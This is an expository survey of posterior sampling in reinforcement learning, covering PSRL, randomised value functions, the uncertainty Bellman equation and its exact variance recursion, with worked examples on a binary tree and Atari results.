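# Uncertainty about action values in posterior-sampling reinforcement learning: propagation, independence and covariance

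## Action values, uncertainty and posterior sampling

Posterior-sampling reinforcement learning is a family of methods for exploring an unfamiliar environment. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work, draws one possibility from it at random, and acts for a while as though that possibility were true. Its observations narrow the distribution, and the agent draws again.

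Posterior sampling is simple to state when the agent has beliefs about the environment itself, but it becomes harder when the agent keeps beliefs only about the long-term value of its actions. Values in different states depend on the same rewards and transitions, and an algorithm that ignores this can draw combinations of values that no environment could produce. Much of the research concerns how to represent the dependence between values efficiently, and when an algorithm can do without it.

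### Policies and action values

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward for each step, with mean $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

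Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an online shop. The state includes the customer's features and the contents of the shopping cart, an action is a product suggestion, and the profit arrives only when the customer checks out. An early suggestion can therefore have a large effect on profit without earning anything at the time.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: it assigns to each state a probability for each action. To compare actions under a policy one needs the Q-function, or action value, which is the expected total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

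$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{first state } s, \text{ first action } a\big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent follows $\pi$ only after the first action, so the Q-function also assigns values to actions that $\pi$ would never choose.

Action values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

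$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a').$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the policy's next action. When the rewards and transitions are known, this definition gives a system of linear equations with one unknown per state-action pair. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to arbitrary starting values converges to it. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the sum of rewards might diverge, so the process has to end at some point. Ho, Singh and Guo (2026), in *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem*, study problems of this kind, in which the agent eventually reaches a terminal state that gives no further reward.

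A policy is greedy with respect to a Q-function if it picks the highest-valued action in every state. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*$, satisfies the same recursion with a maximum over next actions in place of the average. The policy that is greedy with respect to $Q^*$ is optimal, so an agent that knew $Q^*$ would not need to plan. The learning agent does not know $Q^*$ because it does not know the rewards and transitions.

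### Ignorance and chance

The outcome of an action is uncertain for two reasons. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of the environment and the policy, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. A shop that knew the exact probability of each purchase would still not know what the next customer will do, and this aleatoric uncertainty would remain however much sales data it collected. If the shop has to estimate those probabilities, it also has epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as it observes more customers.

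The return, the total reward an agent collects in one run, is subject to both kinds of uncertainty. The action value is an expectation, so chance has already been averaged out. For a fully known environment and a fixed policy, it is a single number, and any spread in an agent's beliefs about it is epistemic. The distinction is easy to miss because "distributional RL", a popular line of work, also attaches a distribution to each value. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, point out that this distribution describes random returns, whereas the one that should guide exploration describes the unknown value function and concentrates on the truth as data accumulate.

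The standard way to handle epistemic uncertainty is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior distribution and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior after each batch of observations. This update can be very simple for transitions. A Dirichlet distribution over the next-state probabilities has one count per possible next state, and each observed transition adds one to the count of the state the agent reached.

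No such direct update exists for action values. In a bandit problem (repeated choices among actions with no lasting consequences), each reward is a noisy measurement of the quantity the agent is trying to estimate. Ho and colleagues stress that in an MDP, an immediate reward is not a noisy observation of long-term value. Data provide information about $Q^*$ only through the Bellman equation. Bayesian methods therefore differ in which quantity they place beliefs over. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) lists environment models, value functions, policy parameters, policy gradients and reward functions as candidates. Environment models and value functions matter most here.

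### Sampling an environment

The idea of acting on a random draw from one's beliefs goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and in bandit problems it carries the name Thompson sampling. Malcolm Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000 as "Bayesian Dynamic Programming". Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, renamed it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL, and gave it a performance guarantee. The agent interacts with the environment in episodes, and each episode goes as follows:

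1. Take the current posterior over MDPs, given everything observed so far.
2. Draw one complete MDP from it, with a definite reward and a definite set of transition probabilities for every state and action.
3. Solve that MDP, as if it were the real one, for its optimal policy.
4. Follow the policy until the episode ends, then update the posterior with the new observations.

Posterior sampling explores without an explicit reward for doing so, because it selects each policy with the probability that the policy is optimal, given the data. It therefore stops selecting policies that the data have ruled out and keeps trying those that might still be optimal. Most earlier algorithms with guarantees relied instead on optimism. They chose actions by an upper estimate of their value, which favored poorly understood actions.

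The usual yardstick is regret, the total reward lost, relative to the optimal policy, while learning. The analysis of PSRL rests on one observation. Given the history, the sampled environment $M_k$ and the true environment $M^*$ have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal in expectation. If $\pi_k$ is the policy for episode $k$ and $V$ denotes expected total reward from the start of the episode, the expected regret of that episode becomes

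$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k} - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\big],$$

which is the gap between what the sampled environment promised for $\pi_k$ and what the real one delivers. The unknown optimal policy has dropped out. If the promise was accurate, the agent loses little. If it was not, the agent has just collected data from the places that its policy visits, and those data correct the belief.

In simulations, PSRL outperformed UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar guarantee. One test was RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming against the current often fails but leads to the large reward. Over 10,000 time steps of the episodic version of RiverSwim, PSRL accumulated a regret of about 69 and UCRL2 about 1,260.

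The 2013 regret bound held for any prior but was looser than necessary, and sharper bounds for unmodified PSRL relied on structural assumptions, such as independent beliefs about different parts of the environment. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a sharper bound without these assumptions. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $K$ episodes and $H$ steps per episode, expected regret grows at most as $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors and a lower-order term. No algorithm can improve on that rate across all priors when rewards and transitions may change from step to step. The bound holds even if the prior correlates rewards and transitions, but the proof assumes that the agent samples exactly from its posterior and solves the sampled MDP exactly.

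### Sampling a value function

Those two assumptions fail at scale. When states are camera images, a table of transition probabilities would be unmanageably large, and solving a new MDP before every episode takes a lot of computation even where a table exists. Randomised value functions avoid both problems. The agent keeps a distribution over Q-functions rather than over environments, draws one Q-function at the start of each episode, and acts greedily with respect to it until the episode ends. The agent has no sampled MDP to solve, and the Q-function can be a neural network that generalises between similar states.

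Osband and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem called deep-sea exploration. An agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each step to the right along the diagonal gives a small negative reward. The bottom right corner holds a chest containing treasure, worth 1, or a bomb, worth −1, which the agent considers equally likely. An agent that moves at random needs $2^N$ episodes on average to reach the chest. If an agent instead draws a whole value function from its posterior for each episode, the chest holds treasure in half of the draws. In those episodes, going right has the higher sampled value in every diagonal cell whose controls the agent has already learnt, and on average the agent learns the best policy within $2N$ episodes. Osband and colleagues use the term deep exploration for carrying out a multi-step plan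 to reach informative states. An agent that redrew its values at every step would not explore this way, because it would keep abandoning its plan.

Researchers are still developing ways to draw such functions with neural networks. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), for example, describes a method that refits the value network to a random reweighting of experience for each episode. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) describe existing deep approximations of value uncertainty as brittle across environments.

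### One environment, one whole Q-function

A belief over environments implies a joint posterior over action values, that is, a distribution over all of them together, even if no one writes it down explicitly. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the Bellman equation for each environment drawn from the belief has one solution, which assigns a value to every state-action pair. Solving it for $N$ draws therefore gives $N$ complete Q-functions, each internally consistent. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) describes an algorithm that does this for small problems.

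Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, treat this implied distribution as the ideal for a randomised value function. They also point out that a Q-function belongs to a particular policy, so a model of its uncertainty needs a reference policy, the fixed policy whose action values the model estimates. PSRL needs no reference policy because it computes the best policy for each sampled environment. Many value-function methods instead draw action values from the implied distribution for one reference policy and then act greedily on the draw, which may not produce the same behaviour as PSRL.

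A joint posterior contains more information than the separate uncertainties of its variables, as an example with two variables shows. Suppose a corridor leads to a door, and behind the door is a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability. All other rewards are zero, and the reference policy always walks down the corridor and opens the door. Let $X$ be the value of entering the corridor and $Y$ the value of opening the door.

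The marginal of $X$ is its distribution considered alone, in which $X$ is 1 or −1 with probability one half each. $Y$ has the same marginal. $X$ and $Y$ are always equal because one unknown fact determines both. Their covariance, $\mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, measures how much they tend to move together, and here it is $1 - 0 = 1$. A factorised posterior keeps both marginals but treats the two values as independent, which sets the covariance to zero.

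| Entering the corridor ($X$) | Opening the door ($Y$) | Probability implied by the environment | Probability under the factorised posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| −1 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The factorised posterior gives each value exactly the right mean and variance. But half of its draws give the corridor a different value from the door it leads to, and the two values never differ in any environment the agent considers possible.

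Action values can be correlated even when the agent's beliefs about rewards are independent. Suppose the corridor gives an unknown reward $c$, the door gives an unknown reward $d$, and the agent's beliefs about the two are independent. Then $X = c + d$ and $Y = d$, so the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ equals the variance of $d$. Independent beliefs about each reward or each set of transition probabilities are common and often reasonable, but independence between values is a much stronger assumption.

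### The binary tree

Janz and colleagues designed a small environment that shows the difference clearly. Their binary tree of size $L$ has states $s_0$ to $s_{2L}$, and the agent starts in $s_0$. In each even-numbered state before the last, the agent can move UP to the next even-numbered state or DOWN to an odd-numbered state, where the episode ends. Reaching $s_{2L}$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other transitions give zero reward, so the agent must move UP $L$ times in a row to get any reward.

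The agent chooses between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a separate random draw in each state decides which of them means UP and which means DOWN. Without this shuffling, $a_1$ could mean UP everywhere, and an agent that happened to prefer $a_1$ could then solve a tree of any size without learning anything about individual states.

A version with $L = 3$ and a single unknown is small enough to work through by hand. It has three decision states, $s_0$, $s_2$ and $s_4$. The agent knows where each action leads, so UP and DOWN can stand for the actions themselves. It also knows that every reward is zero except the one for moving UP in $s_4$, whose expected value $x$ is unknown. Its belief about $x$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$.

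| State | UP leads to | Reward for UP | DOWN leads to | Reward for DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $s_2$ | 0 | $s_1$ (end) | 0 |
| $s_2$ | $s_4$ | 0 | $s_3$ (end) | 0 |
| $s_4$ | $s_6$ (end) | $x$, unknown | $s_5$ (end) | 0 |

The reference policy is uniform, choosing UP and DOWN with probability one half each in every decision state. Rewards are undiscounted, since an episode lasts at most three steps. The tree has six action values, and the agent's uncertainty about all of them comes from the one number $x$.

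## Carrying variance back through the Bellman equation

We can calculate the variance of every action value in this tree by hand. Moving UP in $s_4$ has value $x$ and therefore variance $v$. Moving UP in $s_2$ takes the agent to $s_4$, where the reference policy chooses UP only half the time, so the value is $x/2$. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the variance is $v/4$. One step further back, moving UP in $s_0$ has value $x/4$ and variance $v/16$. The values of the three DOWN actions are known to be zero, so their variances are also zero.

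Larger problems rarely have such simple formulas, and solving many sampled environments to measure the spread of their action values takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018) derived a second recursion in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*. It has the same form as the Bellman equation, with variances in place of values.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

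Suppose the agent draws an environment from its posterior. Let $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ be the mean rewards and transition probabilities in that draw, and let $\hat Q$ be the action values that follow from them under a fixed reference policy $\pi$. Leaving out discounting for the moment,

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat Q(s',a').$$

A bar marks a posterior mean, so $\bar P$ is the transition probability averaged over all draws. The aim is to express the variance of $\hat Q(s,a)$ in terms of the variances one step later.

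This requires some independence assumptions. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that the environment is acyclic, meaning that the agent cannot visit a state twice in one episode, so the value of the next state depends only on later rewards and transitions. Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, state that the argument also requires beliefs about different states to be independent of each other and beliefs about rewards to be independent of beliefs about transitions. Under these conditions, $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ is independent of $\hat Q(s',a')$.

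A standard way to make an environment with loops acyclic is to replace each state with $H$ copies, one for each step of an episode of length $H$. However, if the copies share the same unknown transition probabilities, the agent's beliefs about different copies are not independent.

The remaining assumption is that mean rewards lie in a known interval $[-R_{\max}, R_{\max}]$, so no action value can exceed $Q_{\max} = H R_{\max}$ in absolute value.

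The derivation starts by splitting off the immediate reward, which is independent of everything that follows:

$$\operatorname{var} \hat Q(s,a) = \operatorname{var} \hat r(s,a) + \operatorname{var}\Big(\sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat Q(s',a')\Big).$$

The last term is the variance of a sum whose parts may be correlated. The weights $\pi \bar P$ add up to 1 over all next state-action pairs, so they form a probability distribution. Jensen's inequality, in the form that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, then gives

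$$\operatorname{var}\Big(\sum_{s',a'} \pi \hat P \hat Q'\Big) \le \sum_{s',a'} \pi \bar P\; \frac{\operatorname{var}(\hat P \hat Q')}{\bar P^2},$$

where $\hat Q'$ is short for $\hat Q(s',a')$. The right-hand side contains no covariances between next values. Most of the trouble discussed below comes from this step.

Since $\hat P$ and $\hat Q'$ are independent, the variance of their product is

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat P \hat Q') = \mathbb{E}[\hat Q'^2] \operatorname{var} \hat P + \bar P^2 \operatorname{var} \hat Q' \;\le\; Q_{\max}^2 \operatorname{var} \hat P + \bar P^2 \operatorname{var} \hat Q'.$$

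Substituting this into the previous line produces a Bellman inequality for the variance:

$$\operatorname{var} \hat Q(s,a) \le \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \bar P(s' \mid s,a) \operatorname{var} \hat Q(s',a'),$$

$$\nu(s,a) = \operatorname{var} \hat r(s,a) + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\operatorname{var} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)}{\bar P(s' \mid s,a)}.$$

The term $\nu$ is the local uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from the reward and transition at one state-action pair. The uncertainty Bellman equation replaces the inequality with an equality and calls the solution $u$:

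$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s',a').$$

Backward induction shows that $u$ is an upper bound on the posterior variance. At the end of the episode, both are zero because nothing follows. If $u$ is at least the posterior variance at one step, it is also at least the posterior variance one step earlier, because all the weights in the recursion are non-negative.

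The equation is an ordinary Bellman equation with $\nu$ in place of the reward, so any policy evaluation method can solve it. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the Bellman equation multiplies the next value by $\gamma$, so the variance of that value is multiplied by $\gamma^2$. The 2018 theorem has no discount, but O'Donoghue and colleagues used $\gamma^2$ in their deep-learning version. Squaring the discount shortens the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 100, while a constant local uncertainty of 1 per step adds up to about 50.

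In the running example the transitions are known, so the only local uncertainty is the variance $v$ of the reward for UP in $s_4$. (A normal belief about $x$ breaks the assumption of bounded rewards, but $Q_{\max}$ multiplies only the transition term, which is zero here.) The equation gives UP in $s_4$ its correct variance, $v$. For UP in $s_2$, it averages the variances of the two actions in $s_4$, $v$ and 0, to get $v/2$. The same step gives $v/4$ for UP in $s_0$.

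The true variances are $v/4$ and $v/16$. The true variance falls by a factor of four with each step back, but the bound only halves. In a tree with ten decision states, the bound for UP in $s_0$ would be 512 times the true variance.

### Summing variances and summing standard deviations

A loose bound can still be much better than the alternatives. Many optimistic algorithms give each state-action pair an exploration bonus proportional to the standard deviation of its estimated reward and add up the bonuses along the agent's path. O'Donoghue and colleagues built a small problem to show how this can fail.

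The agent chooses once between two actions. One action gives a single reward with variance $\sigma^2$ and ends the episode. The other leads into a chain of $H$ states, each with an independent reward of variance $\sigma^2/H$. The total reward from the chain also has variance $\sigma^2$, so after $n$ tries of each action the agent should be equally unsure about both.

Summing variances gives this answer. The single reward has posterior variance $\sigma^2/n$. Each reward in the chain has posterior variance $\sigma^2/(Hn)$, and $H$ of them add up to $\sigma^2/n$. The summed bonuses, by contrast, are

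$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} \quad\text{for the single reward, and}\quad \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}} \quad\text{for the chain.}$$

The bonus for the chain is too large by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Standard deviations add up like this only if the errors are perfectly correlated, whereas independent errors partly cancel. Bonuses shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries, so the agent has to try the chain $H$ times as often before the two bonuses match.

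In a simulation with $H = 10$, the single reward had mean 1 and the chain had mean 0. An agent that sampled action values using the variances from the uncertainty Bellman equation soon settled on the single reward. An agent with summed bonuses took much longer and had far higher regret, even though O'Donoghue and colleagues had tuned the size of its bonus. The example favours their equation because the chain has no branches, so nothing is averaged over next actions or next states and the bound is exact.

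### Estimating local uncertainty

To use the equation, an agent needs a number for $\nu$ at each state-action pair. In a small problem it can count. If rewards are Gaussian, the posterior variance of a mean reward is at most $\sigma_r^2/n$ after $n$ visits, where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of a single reward. For transitions with a Dirichlet prior, the sum of $\operatorname{var}\hat P / \bar P$ over the $m$ possible next states is at most $m/n$. Together these give

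$$\nu(s,a) \le \frac{\sigma_r^2 + Q_{\max}^2\, m}{n(s,a)},$$

which is a constant divided by the visit count.

The constant can be very large, and the decline can be slower than necessary. *EUBRL* (2025) measures transition uncertainty by the sum of the Dirichlet variances and shows that this sum shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ and at most as fast as $1/n^2$. The faster rate occurs when an action always leads to the same state. The 2018 formula still falls only as $1/n$ in that case, because it divides each variance by the mean probability. Next states that the agent has never seen have tiny variances, but their mean probabilities are tiny too.

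Counting is useless when the agent hardly ever sees the same state twice, as with camera images. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a quantity from linear regression. Suppose the value of action $a$ is a weighted sum of features, $\phi(s)^\top w_a$, and let the rows of the matrix $\Phi_a$ be the feature vectors of all states in which the agent has taken $a$. If the regression targets have independent noise of variance 1, the least-squares weights have covariance $(\Phi_a^\top \Phi_a)^{-1}$, and the prediction for a state $s$ has variance

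$$\phi(s)^\top (\Phi_a^\top \Phi_a)^{-1} \phi(s).$$

If each state has its own feature, this is exactly $1/n$. When states share features, it acts as an inverse count that generalises, so the variance is small for any state whose features resemble those of states the agent has already tried. The agent can update the matrix after each observation without inverting it again.

In a deep network, the output of the last hidden layer can serve as $\phi(s)$. The estimate then excludes any uncertainty about the features. O'Donoghue and colleagues consider learned features an advantage because they come to represent small but important details, such as the ball in the game Breakout, and leave out changes in the background. But before the agent has found any reward, when exploration matters most, the network has had little opportunity to learn which details are important.

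Zhou and colleagues raise a different objection to counts, which is that count-based uncertainty keeps shrinking with more data even when the agent's model of the environment is too simple to become accurate. They train several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and measure the variance across networks of the reward plus the value of the next state. Summing these local variances along a simulated trajectory gives the uncertainty of the action values. They use this uncertainty to encourage exploration and to limit policy changes where the model is unreliable.

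### The Atari experiment

In 2018, O'Donoghue and colleagues tested their method on 57 Atari games. They started from DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that learns action values with a neural network and explores by taking a random action a small fraction of the time. They replaced the random actions with posterior sampling but did not change how the agent learned action values. They added a second output to the network and trained it to estimate the uncertainties, using the last-layer estimate as the local term. Gradients from this output did not reach the shared layers, so training it could not disturb the value estimates. The addition slowed the agent by about 10%.

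They trained each agent three times per game for 200 million frames, which took about eight days on one graphics processor. A one-step version updated each uncertainty from the next state alone. An $n$-step version accumulated local uncertainty over 150 steps before each update, which moves information back to earlier states faster. For comparison, they ran an agent that added the square root of the same local uncertainty to its rewards as a conventional bonus.

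| Agent | Median score, % of human | Mean score, % of human | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 689 | 21 |
| DQN with exploration bonus | 77 | 473 | 24 |
| Uncertainty equation, one-step | 95 | 776 | 26 |
| Uncertainty equation, $n$-step | 126 | 440 | 35 |

The medians are more informative than the means, which depend heavily on one game, Atlantis, where DQN scored more than 28,000% of the human level. The $n$-step agent was the best of the four in 32 games and the one-step agent in 14. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must complete a long sequence of moves before it scores, the $n$-step agent reached about 3,000 points after 500 million frames with a slightly higher exploration setting. DQN scored nothing there in the main experiment.

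The comparison with the bonus agent is most relevant to the two-action example, since both methods used the same local uncertainty. However, the bonus agent also kept its random actions, so the comparison is not a clean test. The results also provide little evidence about the theorem, because Atari games contain loops, the policy kept changing during training, and the local uncertainty was only a rough estimate. The agent also multiplied every standard deviation by 0.01, a factor that O'Donoghue and colleagues chose by a parameter sweep. They call the method a heuristic. The results show that a learned uncertainty signal can improve on random exploration, and the gap between the one-step and $n$-step versions suggests that how fast the signal travels matters a great deal.

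These scores are now out of date. Janz and colleagues' method, Successor Uncertainties, soon reached a median of 209% on 49 games. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which explores with novelty bonuses, scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games.

### From a bound to an exact recursion

The 2018 bound is loose for two separate reasons. Zhou and colleagues dealt with the first, the factor $Q_{\max}^2$. It treats every uncertain transition as though the largest conceivable value depended on it, even when all the possible next states are about equally good. They replaced the local uncertainty with

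$$w(s,a) = \operatorname{var}\Big(\hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \bar V(s')\Big),$$

where $\bar V(s')$ is the posterior mean value of the next state, and proved that the resulting bound is tighter.

The difference can be large. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with mean values 5 and 6, $Q_{\max}$ is 10, and the reward is known. The agent's belief about the transition is a Dirichlet distribution with mean probabilities of one half and a total count of 99, so each probability has variance 0.0025. The 2018 formula gives a local uncertainty of 1. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives 0.0025, because the two next states differ in value by only 1.

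This change has no effect on the running example, where the transitions are known and the transition term was already zero. The excess there comes entirely from Jensen's inequality, and *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) shows how to remove it. Under the same assumptions of an acyclic environment and independent beliefs, the paper's recursion gives the posterior variance exactly.

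One way to obtain their result is to calculate a single variance twice. Draw an environment from the posterior, let the next state and action occur at random in it, and record the value $\hat Q(s',a')$ of that next pair. The recorded number varies partly because environments differ in their average next value, $\hat m = \sum \pi \hat P \hat Q'$, and partly because next pairs differ in value within each environment. Its total variance is therefore

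$$\operatorname{var}(\hat m) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\pi,\hat P}(\hat Q')\big],$$

where the inner variance is taken over next pairs in one drawn environment. Now sort the same recordings by next pair. Because $\hat P$ and $\hat Q'$ are independent, each pair turns up with probability $\pi \bar P$, and its recorded values have mean $\bar Q(s',a')$ and variance $U(s',a')$, the posterior variance of that action value. The total is then

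$$\sum_{s',a'} \pi \bar P\, U(s',a') + \operatorname{Var}_{\pi,\bar P}(\bar Q').$$

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $\operatorname{var}(\hat m)$ gives the exact recursion, here with discounting and unknown rewards:

$$U(s,a) = \operatorname{var} \hat r(s,a) + \gamma^2\, \ell(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s',a'),$$

$$\ell(s,a) = \operatorname{Var}_{\pi,\bar P}(\bar Q') - \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\pi,\hat P}(\hat Q')\big].$$

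Compared with the bound of Zhou and colleagues, the new local term is smaller by

$$g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\pi,\hat P}(\hat Q' - \bar Q')\big],$$

which is never negative. This gap measures how much the errors in the next values differ from one another within an environment. Such errors partly cancel when the Bellman equation averages over next pairs, and the earlier bounds give no credit for the cancellation. The gap is zero if the agent already knows the next values. It is also zero if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, because there is then only one next pair and nothing to average.

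The local uncertainty $\ell$ can be negative, and in the running example it must be. All the mean values are zero, so the first part of $\ell$ vanishes. For UP in $s_2$, the next values are $x$ and 0 with equal probability. Their variance within one environment is $x^2/4$, which averages to $v/4$ over the belief about $x$. The local term is therefore $-v/4$. Adding the $v/2$ carried back from $s_4$ gives $v/4$, the correct variance.

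| Action | Value | Exact variance | Variance from the 2018 equation | Exact local term, including reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP in $s_4$ | $x$ | $v$ | $v$ | $v$ |
| UP in $s_2$ | $x/2$ | $v/4$ | $v/2$ | $-v/4$ |
| UP in $s_0$ | $x/4$ | $v/16$ | $v/4$ | $-v/16$ |

Luis and colleagues give an example with unknown transitions. One transition probability is 0.7 or 0.6 and another is 0.5 or 0.4, with both values equally likely in each case, which makes four possible environments. A later state, $s_2$, has a variance of 25 under both recursions. The starting state leads to $s_2$ with an average probability of 0.65, so both recursions carry back 0.65 × 25 = 16.25. The bound of Zhou and colleagues then adds a local uncertainty of 5.0, giving 21.3. The exact recursion adds −0.6, giving 15.7, which is the true variance. Zhou and colleagues' bound is therefore about 36% too high here,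 and the bound from the 2018 equation is looser still.

### Does the tighter variance help?

Luis and colleagues tested the recursion with agents that use the variance optimistically, choosing the policy with the highest mean value plus one standard deviation. They sampled five environments from the posterior, solved each, and used the solutions to estimate the local terms. They ran the agents for 1,000 episodes on grids of various sizes in a version of the deep-sea problem. The exact recursion had lower regret at every size than the bound of Zhou and colleagues, the plain variance across the five solutions, and PSRL. It also had the lowest regret in a maze of seven connected rooms, even though the maze's loops violate the acyclic assumption.

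Some of this advantage might come from exploring less. In deep-sea exploration, a larger multiple of the standard deviation raised the regret of every optimistic variant, so a method with smaller variances has an advantage at the same multiple. Luis and colleagues varied the multiple and found that the exact recursion still did best overall. Markou and Rasmussen, whom they cite, had earlier traced higher regret in small problems to the looseness of the 2018 bound.

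When the assumptions fail, negative local terms can push the estimated variance below zero, so Luis and colleagues set a minimum for these terms. They used zero for the seven rooms and −0.05 for the deep-sea problem. A minimum of zero keeps the estimate between the true variance and the bound of Zhou and colleagues, but it can lose the whole improvement over that bound. In the running example, it would turn $v/4$ and $v/16$ back into $v/2$ and $v/4$.

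The exact version proved hard to use with neural networks. In a follow-up, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) report that even the positive part of the local term was typically around 0.001, too small to train a network on reliably. They replaced it with the variance of the action value across an ensemble of value networks. This proxy is easy to compute, but it counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, since the variance of an action value already includes the uncertainty from later steps. In the running example, it would give $3v/4$ for UP in $s_2$ and $7v/16$ for UP in $s_0$, which is looser than the 2018 equation. The proxy still performed best overall among the methods they compared on six simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, and it beat the others on four of them.

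Diaz-Bone and colleagues reported a similar result in 2026. Their network learns to cancel a fixed random function at the state-action pairs the agent has visited, and the remainder serves as the local uncertainty. A second network carries these remainders back through time. Keeping their signs preserves a full distribution over value functions, but the agent explored a point maze and a simulated running robot more thoroughly when the network carried back absolute values. Absolute values cannot cancel, so they accumulate along a path much as summed standard deviations do. A strong, stable signal may therefore help a deep-learning agent more than an accurate variance does, at least when the agent explores optimistically.

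### The missing covariances

Janz and colleagues say that a model propagates uncertainty if every action value has the mean and variance implied by the belief over environments. The exact recursion does this when its assumptions hold, while the 2018 equation does it only where its bound is tight. Neither recursion describes how the action values vary together.

In the running example, the three UP values are $x$, $x/2$ and $x/4$. Each determines the other two, and their covariance matrix is

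$$\begin{pmatrix} v & v/2 & v/4 \\ v/2 & v/4 & v/8 \\ v/4 & v/8 & v/16 \end{pmatrix},$$

with rows and columns in the order $s_4$, $s_2$, $s_0$. The exact recursion returns the diagonal of this matrix, and the 2018 equation returns upper bounds on the diagonal. Neither contains an unknown for any other entry. This keeps them cheap: a problem with 1,000 state-action pairs has 1,000 variances but 499,500 distinct covariances.

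The exact recursion itself depends on covariances. The local term $\ell$ measures how much the next values differ within one environment, which depends on how they vary together, so it cannot be calculated from their separate variances. For small problems, the algorithm of Luis and colleagues has five complete Q-functions but keeps only one variance per state-action pair.

An optimistic agent that adds a bonus to each action value does not need the covariances between action values, but an agent that samples its action values has to assume something about them. O'Donoghue and colleagues set them all to zero by approximating the posterior as a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, and drew each action value independently.

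## Sampling action values independently

The assumption that action values are independent is twenty years older than the uncertainty Bellman equation. In *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998), Dearden, Friedman and Russell gave every state-action pair its own posterior and had the agent sample from each one separately. They expected the assumption to be false but used it because it kept the method simple. Janz and colleagues later showed that if a task requires a long sequence of correct actions, an agent that samples values independently may explore no better than one that acts at random.

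### Bayesian Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state-action pair, an estimate of its optimal value. After each step, the agent moves this estimate part of the way towards a bootstrapped target, the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Dearden and colleagues replaced the single number with a distribution. They assumed the return from a state-action pair is normally distributed, with unknown mean (the action value) and unknown variance. Four numbers per pair describe the agent's beliefs about both.

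They assumed that the agent's prior beliefs about different pairs are independent, which they called "fairly innocuous". They also assumed that the beliefs stay independent however much the agent observes, but thought this was "likely to be violated" because the Bellman equation relates the values to one another. The assumption about prior beliefs can also fail. In the running example, the agent has no data about the reward $x$, yet its beliefs about the three UP values are already perfectly correlated because it knows where each action leads.

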